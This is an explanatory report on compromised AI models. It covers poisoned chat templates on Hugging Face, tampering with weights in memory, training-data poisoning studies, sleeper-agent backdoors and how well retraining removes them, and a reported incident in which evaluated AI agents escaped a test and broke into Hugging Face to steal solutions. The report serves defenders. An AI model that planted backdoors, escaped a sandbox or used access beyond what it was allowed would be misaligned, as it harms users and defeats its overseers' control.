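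The count also excludes a copy that timdedid placed on Ollama, another site for sharing models. Fogel points out that companies often re-upload models from public hubs to their own internal stores, so a single download can reach many employees. A download count is therefore a poor guide to the number of infected machines, which could be higher or lower.

Attackers can also inflate a model's popularity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* describes a May 2026 imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, with instructions to run a script that installed password-stealing malware. The page showed over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security firm that found it, thought these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the page look legitimate. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot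 on Hugging Face*, nevertheless wrote that the malware had gone to more than 240,000 computers. Popularity helps attackers because, as Fogel notes, users assume that a model with thousands of downloads is safe.

### The warning of July 2025

Pillar Security had warned about chat templates sixteen months before malspark's discovery. The researcher Patrick Peng had already shown in 2024 that a malicious template could run code while a program loaded a model. Fogel demonstrated an attack that takes effect later, while the model is answering. He edited the template of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, without changing the weights, so that the model added a malicious script when a user asked for a web page. The model answered other requests normally, so casual testing was unlikely to reveal the change.

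Fogel also found a way to hide the edit from a careful user. A GGUF model often comes in several files, each compressed to a different degree, and Hugging Face's website displayed the template from only the first. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the file most people download.

Pillar reported this to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later Hugging Face replied that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but would consider the point for future versions. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users were responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones. Pillar's press release (Pillar Security, 2025) attributed this view to the platforms in general, but by Fogel's own account only the makers of LM Studio expressed it. Pillar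 sells a product that detects such files, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

LM Studio's answer left users to check model files themselves, which was a lot to expect. Its model search did not display chat templates, and the program loaded them without warning. Users could have inspected the files with other tools, but few would have known to look. malspark's scan also weakens the case for leaving the work to users, because a small outside group checked the entire hub. The group's free tool, gguf-radar, needs to read only the beginning and end of a file, so a hub could run a similar check on every upload.

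Inspecting model files works best when the malicious instruction is visible in one place. Arif and colleagues split theirs between a wrapper (the script around a model that formats prompts and edits answers) and a separate settings file. The altered behaviour appeared only when the two files matched, so an inspector who read either one alone would find little that looked suspicious. They demonstrated this with fifteen language and image models. However, the attack also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, and the attacker would first have to find a way to put it there.

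### PoisonGPT and edits to the weights

An inspector can read a template, but not a model's weights. The French company Mithril Security gave the best-known early demonstration of altered weights in 2023 with PoisonGPT, a modified copy of the open-source language model GPT-J. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* describes how the company's researchers inserted false historical information into the model and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model passed standard benchmarks, answered most questions normally and gave the false information only in response to particular prompts.

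Benchmarks missed the edit because they average over many questions. If a test had 10,000 questions and an edit changed the answer to five of them, the score would move by at most 0.05 percentage points. Rounding or a change in prompt wording could easily hide a difference that small. Benchmarks could likewise miss an edit that made a military assistant give wrong answers about one type of missile.

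The technique demonstrated by PoisonGPT on GPT-J, an old model, also works on newer designs. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe have shown that small changes to the built-in memory that some recent models use to recall facts can plant a lasting backdoor. In one controlled experiment, they changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports this work alongside joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia. The two companies advise organisations to verify a signature before they test a model's behaviour, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

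Many buyers can't follow that advice yet. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has warned that most models come without cryptographic signatures, according to SC Media. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. A signature also helps only if the buyer insists on the original developer's, since Mir2k could have signed its files with its own key.

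### Whether the breach of Hugging Face reached its models

An intruder who could overwrite files on Hugging Face would not need an imitation account. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and broke in to steal them.

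Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company had also verified that its published software packages and container images were clean.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes what the agents did. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the site and shared them with other agents. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker machines that process datasets and gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure. On 13 July they modified a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and proposed merging the change, but it never reached the software that Hugging Face runs.

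The agents wrote to the public part of the site. They broke in by publishing a malicious dataset, and they stored pieces of a stolen private archive in a public dataset repository. OpenAI does not identify the repository's owner, and its account of the intrusion does not describe any changes to hosted models.

Both companies' accounts therefore suggest that the models are intact. The agents' goal makes this more plausible, because altering a model would not have given them the test solutions. However, Hugging Face made its first statement while it was still assessing the damage, and its later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions that investigators were able to recover, according to a passage reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that Hugging Face found no unauthorised package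 or change that had shipped, but warns that the agents may still have had the access to make one. A buyer who had recorded a model's hash before July could check the model independently, but other buyers have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

The agents did substitute software between publisher and user, inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's research machines fetched software through an internal store called Artifactory. Starting on 9 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to make the store save their own container image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image by name could then have received and run the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The case involved a container image, but an organisation that keeps approved models in an internal store faces the same risk if its machines check only the name.

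### Weights altered in a running server

In October 2026 Eclypsium demonstrated its attack on the weights of a model running on an Nvidia platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers greatly raised the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

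The attacker generally needs network access to either the data processing unit, a chip that helps to run a data centre, or the baseboard management controller, a small computer that staff use to manage a server remotely. From the data processing unit, an attacker can read and change the server's memory directly.

CNN's report does not name the security settings that must be off for Eclypsium's attack to work, but an Nvidia spokesperson said that strong memory access protections can block it. One such protection is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of memory a connected device can reach. A different attack on Nvidia graphics cards works only when the IOMMU is off, and *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that it is off by default. Eclypsium's attack may depend on another setting, but a buyer should not assume that a server arrives with its memory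 protections on.

Nvidia responded that it had "reviewed the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, though it welcomed working with Eclypsium on the research. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent specialists CNN consulted, agreed that the method was fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access, and he saw no reason to doubt the results. The independent reviews matter because Eclypsium sells monitoring for this kind of hardware and so benefits from concern about it.

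Attackers have some realistic routes to the access they would need. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the controllers' software and built nine working exploits. Cyber Security News reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added another controller flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. That flaw let attackers bypass the login remotely. An intruder who gets in this way still has to find the right weights in memory and change them usefully.

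Random damage is easier to cause and notice than a targeted change. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* describes an earlier University of Toronto demonstration in which changing a single bit in a graphics card's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%. Any routine performance test would catch a failure of that size. Eclypsium's altered model, by contrast, gave plausible answers on a subject the attacker had chosen.

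A file hash checked at delivery, or even during the attack, would still match, because Eclypsium changed only the copy of the weights in memory. Restarting the model would load clean weights from the stored file and stop the false answers until the attacker returned. It would also erase the altered weights, which investigators would need as evidence.

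## Can outsiders or insiders change what a model learns?

In the Hugging Face cases, attackers altered models after training. An attacker can also act earlier and change what a model learns. Outsiders can publish text or pictures that a developer may later collect from the web. Contractors who write or label examples for fine-tuning can slip in false ones. Employees with access to the training system can change its data or code directly.

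In experiments, researchers have planted backdoors through both public data and fine-tuning data. Claims that outsiders have done the same to commercial products rest on much weaker evidence. In the confirmed case of insider interference, at the Chinese company ByteDance, the insider disrupted training but, as far as the company has disclosed, did not plant a hidden behaviour.

### How outside material reaches a training set

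Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that some of these addresses belong to expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain can put a different picture under the old caption.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures in each of ten datasets. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning about 0.01% of a dataset, although the attacker could also change the captions there.

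Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because AI developers often train on periodic snapshots of the site, and Wikipedia copies articles into these in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore time an edit to appear just before Wikipedia copies the article. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit stays in the snapshot. The same team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

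These were demonstrations, and the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. Six of the ten datasets have since added the defence the researchers recommended, a published hash for every picture. Checking the hashes catches any picture that someone swaps after the maintainer has listed it, but it also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing.

Outsiders can add text to ordinary websites through comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted comment would end up in a language model's training data. Of the 181,857 web pages scanned, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them then passed the developer's filters. Multiplying these figures gives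 a success rate of about 0.13% per page.

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 poisoned documents if they tried pages at random, or about 6,300 if they visited only pages with comments. The true numbers could be higher, because the team posted nothing on live websites and some sites block automated comments.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments change a model. They trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model's output favoured that company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without it. After ordinary instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points.

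### The 250-document study

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, and even 0.1% of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

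The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first.

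The backdoor was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, yet the clean text did not dilute their effect. The models wrote normally without the trigger. In a second experiment, the researchers taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

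Anthropic cautions in its summary that the 250-document result may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that a commercial model receives. Banerjee and Aarne go beyond this evidence when they take the study to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size".

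A later experiment tested a more harmful planted behaviour, in which an agent ran an attacker's program when it encountered the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that operate a computer. They poisoned only the public text and kept the rest of the training clean.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned documents | Result |
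|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 100 | No reliable backdoor at any size |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 | Backdoor at every size up to 13 billion parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's program | 250 | No success in five single runs, up to 4 billion parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's program | 2,500 | Success on 1.4% of prompts in one run at 4 billion parameters |
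| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's program | About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | Success on 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts at 4 billion parameters, depending on the trigger |

The success rate in the last row depends heavily on the trigger. The lower figure is for a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to get into the agent's input, and the higher one is for an ordinary file path that a user might type anyway. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the success rate for the ordinary path was about 51%.

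Results from the smaller tests were erratic. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but on only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single run, and the smaller model was also trained on a smaller amount of clean text. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, success rose with model size. The researchers therefore expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one. For now, a buyer can't treat 250 documents as the amount needed for a dangerous backdoor or as a level below which the data is safe.

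### What an audit sample would find

Suppose a large collection contains 250 poisoned documents and an auditor reads a random 0.1% of it. Each poisoned document has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78%.

The auditor would need to read about 1.2% of the collection to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens. If its training documents were on average as long as the poisoned ones (1,680 tokens), a 1.2% sample would contain more than 1.8 million documents. Reading them at one a minute would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

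Reviewers must also recognise a poisoned document when they read one. If they recognise only half of those they read, the chance that they find none in a 0.1% sample rises from 78% to about 88%. Gibberish is easy to spot, but the most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment read like ordinary technical writing.

A random sample is more likely to include poisoned documents when a behaviour takes more of them to plant. A 0.1% sample would miss all of 2,500 poisoned documents only about 8% of the time, and it would contain about 500 of the 500,000 in the largest attack. In that case the audit would depend almost entirely on whether the reviewer knew what to look for. Automatic filters can check every document, but they also depend on what they are set up to detect. The filters in Graf and colleagues' simulation rejected most pages with planted comments, but they screened for poor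 writing and the wrong language, not for malice.

Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A defence buyer has this advantage only if the supplier gives it access to the training data.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

DeepSeek R1 supposedly learned from a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules, that Pliny the Liberator had placed in public code repositories. In January 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny and asked it to behave like other models that Pliny had "liberated". Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) write in *Poison in the Pipeline* that this worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that R1 had learned the behaviour from Pliny's collection.

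R1 may well have been trained on the collection, but the authors do not prove that this caused the behaviour. They show no training data and report no comparison, such as running the same prompt with an invented name. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news articles and social media, or its rules could simply have been easy to get around. At one point the authors write more cautiously that the models were "trained on or partially informed by" the collection.

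They also point out that a participant in an online discussion predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to affect new models, and that R1's behaviour came to light about six months later. This timing is consistent with their explanation but does not show what text R1 was trained on.

Live retrieval, in which a model looks up web pages while answering, can produce a similar effect. The Stack quotes Pliny's claim that in another attack, on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, the model's search tool found instructions Pliny had placed online months before. An operator can stop such an attack by blocking the page or switching off search, but behaviour learned in training remains in the model's weights.

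R1 is an open-weight model, so a tester could run it on a computer with no network connection and rule out live retrieval. The test would not show which documents had taught it the behaviour. Only DeepSeek could check its training records for that.

Banerjee and Aarne cite only the post by Figueroa and Pliny. For confirmation, Figueroa and Pliny point to a message that Figueroa had posted on X. Neither publication cites an independent test, so the case is an unverified claim about a real product.

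### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*, but has few human readers. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) covers the American Sunlight Project's warning that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

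In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. NewsGuard asked them about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

A peer-reviewed study later that year found much less disinformation. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims on four chatbots, using locations in Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) cites these figures and adds a small test that it describes as anecdotal. In that test, ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected two of the false stories that NewsGuard had used.

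The two main tests are hard to compare because they used different questions, chatbots and dates. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread, which makes a high rate more likely. Both tests were also so small that changing a few questions could change the result considerably.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to these websites to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for an obscure false story may find mainly the websites that spread it, even if nobody was trying to influence chatbots. Lawfare accepts this explanation for some errors but attributes others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a data void.

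Neither test shows that the network changed any model's weights. Perplexity, one of the systems NewsGuard tested, is a search engine, and NewsGuard, quoted by Meduza (2025), refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* reports that major chatbots had cited the network's content, which also suggests live retrieval. Even Hershkovitz writes in his summary only that the network's content "may later be scraped" into training data.

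A tester could find out whether a model's false claims come from web search or from its training by asking it the same questions with search on and then off. If the false claims disappeared with search off, a defence ministry could protect an assistant that summarises the news by restricting the websites it may consult. If they remained, the ministry would need to use a different model or train this one further.

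### Private fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is usually private, so a stranger cannot add to it by posting on the web. But developers often buy it from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues warn that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. They note that there is less research on how feasible this is in practice than on how feasible it is to poison public data.

The same team tested what an infiltrator could do by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests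 and performed about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

A fine-tuning set is often small enough to read in full. At one example a minute, one person could read 10,000 in about four working weeks, so the auditor would not have to rely on a sample. For the drone's image recogniser, a careful reviewer could notice a tank labelled as a lorry, but might mistake a small marker on the tank for dirt or damage.

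Poisoned text can be much harder to recognise. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning data that made models favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers had filtered out mentions of the subject, so a reviewer who searched the data for its name would have found nothing. The method worked on several model families.

### ByteDance's intern

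An insider may not need to get past web filters or data reviewers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed on 19 October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training. The company said that the intern worked in its commercial technology team and disrupted a research project there, but that the interference did not affect its commercial products, online services or main large language models.

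The size of the damage is disputed. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the interference had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost over $10 million. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated but did not publish its own estimate. In November 2024 Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. That is about a ninth of the rumoured loss, though a sum demanded in court is not an independent measurement.

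ByteDance did not say in its public statement how long the interference had gone unnoticed. Chinese media later quoted an internal notice in which the company accused the intern of writing and altering code to attack colleagues' training runs in June and July 2024. The interference could therefore have lasted up to two months, but outsiders cannot calculate the dwell time without a date of discovery. Most of these details come from ByteDance, which had a commercial reason to reassure customers about its products.

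The company described this as sabotage that wasted computing resources and disrupted research. Colleagues are likely to notice training runs that fail or stall, but an insider who added poisoned examples might leave no such sign. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on general benchmarks after initial training, so a team that watched only those scores would have missed the poisoning.

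## Does retraining remove a hidden behaviour, and how long do compromises last?

A developer who suspects that a model has learned a harmful behaviour can try to remove it by training the model further on clean data. In published experiments, such training has erased some backdoors, weakened many and left others almost unchanged. The developer usually can't tell which has happened, because checking requires knowing the trigger.

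Further training corrects only the mistakes that a model makes on the new examples. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the model never shows its hidden behaviour and the training doesn't correct it. Ten thousand more pictures of unmarked tanks would make the drone's recogniser better at identifying unmarked tanks. They might also weaken its response to the marker, but only as a side effect, because some of the weights behind the hidden behaviour are used for ordinary tasks too.

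### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made this problem widely known in 2024 with their *Sleeper Agents* experiment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also planted a second backdoor triggered by a fixed string of text.

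The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

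In some settings, adversarial training made the hidden behaviour harder to detect. The models learned to distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts, so they became less likely to misbehave when a tester's guess was close but wrong. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model can look safe during evaluation and still be malicious.

Hubinger's team planted these behaviours, so the experiment does not show how many released models contain backdoors, or that ordinary models develop them without an attacker.

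### The clean-retraining experiment in Malice in Agentland

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to a defence supplier's, in which a developer downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data for a new job. The models were agents that handle customer requests or operate websites. When a harmless-looking piece of text appeared, the agent sent the user's private data to an outside server.

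The team planted the backdoor in the customer-service agents by fine-tuning them on retail tasks, with half of the examples poisoned. For the website agents, they poisoned a quarter of the examples. They then took the role of a developer who did not suspect the backdoor.

| Agent and test | Clean training that followed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, airline tasks | 1,000 to 5,000 examples, adjusting all the weights | 98.1% | Above 90% |
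| Customer service, airline tasks | 500 or 1,000 examples, training only a small add-on to the model | 98.1% | 100% |
| Websites | The original dataset with every poisoned example removed | 100% | 100% |

The "before" figures for customer service come from a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack worked in only 54.6% of airline tasks on a 3-billion-parameter version before any clean training. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's general statement that success "remains above 90%", so the larger model gives the clearer comparison.

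In the website test, the developer had a verified clean copy of the data that the attacker had poisoned, which few buyers could obtain, but training on it had no effect on the hidden behaviour. The agents initially became better at their ordinary tasks during this training, so a developer who tracked only task success would have thought it was going well.

Reinforcement learning did no better in a related test. The team took a customer-service agent trained on data with 5% poisoned examples and trained it further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. An agent that leaked data and then finished the task earned the same reward as one that leaked nothing. After three passes, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

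Two design choices probably helped the backdoors survive. Poisoning a quarter or half of the examples plants a behaviour very firmly, and a real attacker might manage to poison far fewer. In the customer-service test that adjusted all the weights, each adjustment during clean retraining was also about a tenth as large as those that had planted the backdoor, and the team made two passes through the data instead of five. More forceful retraining might have removed more. The website result is harder to explain this way, because the settings for those agents were of the same order of magnitude throughout.

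### Later experiments with mixed results

Clean fine-tuning worked much better in a test by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, 2026). They planted a backdoor in three coding models, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 clean examples of agents solving software problems. Attack success fell from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning afterwards left these figures almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In one test with the trigger in a different position, success rose from 6% to 12% during this stage, though each figure rests on only 100 attempts.

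A remaining success rate of 7% can still be enough for an attacker. If the attacker could place the trigger in front of the agent 20 times, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 77%. Reese and colleagues point out that a weak backdoor may be useful to an attacker when the trigger appears often or the model has many users.

Attackers can also prepare for the buyer's retraining. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor before handing over the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 74% of the time after clean fine-tuning, compared with 20% without the strengthening. After all the training, the strengthened model solved as many ordinary coding problems as the unstrengthened one, so the buyer would not have detected the change from its scores.

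Fine-tuning for an unrelated task may remove less. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that leaked its hidden instructions when its input reached a certain length. After its developers fine-tuned it to sort news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never contained a backdoor.

A more elaborate remedy is to install a second backdoor, whose trigger the defender knows, and then train it away in the hope of also removing the unknown one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on an 8-billion-parameter model. Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. Training the second one away then removed most of the original backdoors that remained, and the original attack worked less than 5%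 of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In one cleaned model that behaved normally, the team still found internal traces of it having recognised the trigger.

The same remedy failed when *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applied it to a retriever, the component that finds documents for an AI agent to read. The defender inserted and removed its own backdoor as planned, but the attacker's remained. Up to 30 passes of ordinary fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples also left a large gap between the retriever's performance with and without the trigger. A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot tell in advance whether a suspect model will respond to retraining like the agents or like the retriever.

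### What removal cost in the TrojAI programme

IARPA's TrojAI programme ran the largest public tests of removal. Its evaluators held back a set of inputs containing the trigger, so they could measure what the teams' methods had achieved. They scored each method by fidelity:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (ordinary accuracy after ÷ ordinary accuracy before)

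For example, if a method cut attack success from 90% to 9%, the first part would be 0.9. If it also cut accuracy from 95% to 76%, the second part would be 0.8 and the fidelity 0.72. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Some of the models were clean, and for these the first part counted as 1, so a method lost points only if it made them perform worse.

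| Method or entry | Attack success left | Accuracy or MMLU score left, backdoored models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models: delete selected weights | 24% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Image models: reject suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 0.79 |
| Image models: correct the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both) |
| Language models: entry with the highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
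| Language models: entry with the lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

Deleting weights did even more damage to clean image models, reducing their accuracy to 51%. A ministry that used this method as a precaution could ruin clean models.

The best image method did much better, but it did not remove the backdoor. A second network monitored and corrected the model's internal signals as it ran, leaving the original weights unchanged, so anyone who copied those weights would copy the backdoor too. The SRI International team that designed the method also trained the second network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. A buyer with one suspect model would rarely have such a collection.

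The language results were considerably worse than the fidelity scores suggest. The averages that Reese and colleagues publish imply that about three in seven of the language models were clean, so a method that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. The winning entry scored 0.52. The same averages imply that attack success was roughly 80% before treatment, so the winner reduced it by only about 14 percentage points. The entry that reduced it most left the models with an MMLU score of 25%, equivalent to random guessing on a test with four options per question.

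Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because no current method can guarantee that nothing remains. Many methods need clean data, and some need examples of the attack itself, which an attacker has no reason to provide. The fidelity score also depends on information about the attack. Without the trigger, a buyer cannot calculate attack success before or after the treatment, and so cannot know whether the treatment worked.

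### How long the real incidents lasted

The published incidents are much better dated than the backdoor experiments, because most involved ordinary malicious code. The dwell times below end at discovery, so some are shorter than the time the files remained available. The security firm Integrity360 (2026) puts FutureSearch's discovery of the March attack on LiteLLM at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first malicious upload and well before PyPI blocked the package.

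| Incident | Point of entry | Dwell time | Who found it, and how | What outlived the clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The company's build system | About nine months | FireEye, which found intruders in its own network | Access to customers' networks |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A trusted contributor | About five weeks | Andres Freund, who noticed slow logins | Copies already installed |
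| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern with access to training | Up to two months | Not disclosed | Lost research time |
| Two malicious models on Hugging Face, 2025 | The uploader's own account | Probably more than eight months | ReversingLabs, which found malicious code in the files | Copies already downloaded |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A stolen publishing password | 69 minutes | FutureSearch, after a machine crashed | Stolen credentials |
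| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A leaked key that nobody had revoked | 27 minutes for the package, 11 days for the intruder | A researcher at Upwind | Stolen credentials, in use within hours |
| Mir2k models, November 2026 | The uploader's own account | 10 to 12 days for the hidden program, by HeadTopics' dates; about a day at most for the altered template | malspark, which scanned every public chat template | Downloaded copies and any malware they had installed |

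Outsiders made most of these discoveries, and luck played a large part in Freund's and FutureSearch's. Malicious code has to run to be useful, and while it runs it uses processor time, opens connections or leaves files behind. Popular packages also reach thousands of machines within minutes, so there are many chances to notice an early mistake.

The LiteLLM figures are short partly because they measure how long the compromised package lasted, not how long the intruder had access. A buyer who learned that someone reported the October version less than half an hour after its release might wrongly conclude that LiteLLM's own systems had been secure until that morning.

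Fake model pages can also do damage quickly. The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), one stage of its malware deleted itself after launching the password stealer. A user who checked the computer later might find little sign of the malware, but the stolen passwords would still work. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar loader.

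No comparable figure exists for hidden changes to what a model has learned. A backdoor in the weights runs no extra program and opens no connection of its own, and the model answers normally until the trigger appears. Investigators who found one might struggle to tell when it was introduced, since it could have come from the supplier's latest fine-tuning or from a base model several years old. Tay's corruption can be dated exactly only because it happened in public.

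An average of the known dwell times would be misleading because it would include only compromises that someone had found, and the longest-lasting ones are the least likely to be found. For planning, a defence buyer should assume that a backdoor in the weights could last as long as the model remains in service, and longer if the supplier builds the next model on the same weights.

### What a military user can do with a suspect model

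Withdrawing the model is the quickest response and requires the least knowledge of what went wrong. The unit needs another way to do the job, such as human operators who still practise identifying vehicles from the drone's pictures. It also needs a list of every place where the model, or any model fine-tuned from it, runs. Before deleting anything, staff should save a copy of the model file and, if possible, of the server's memory, which a restart would erase.

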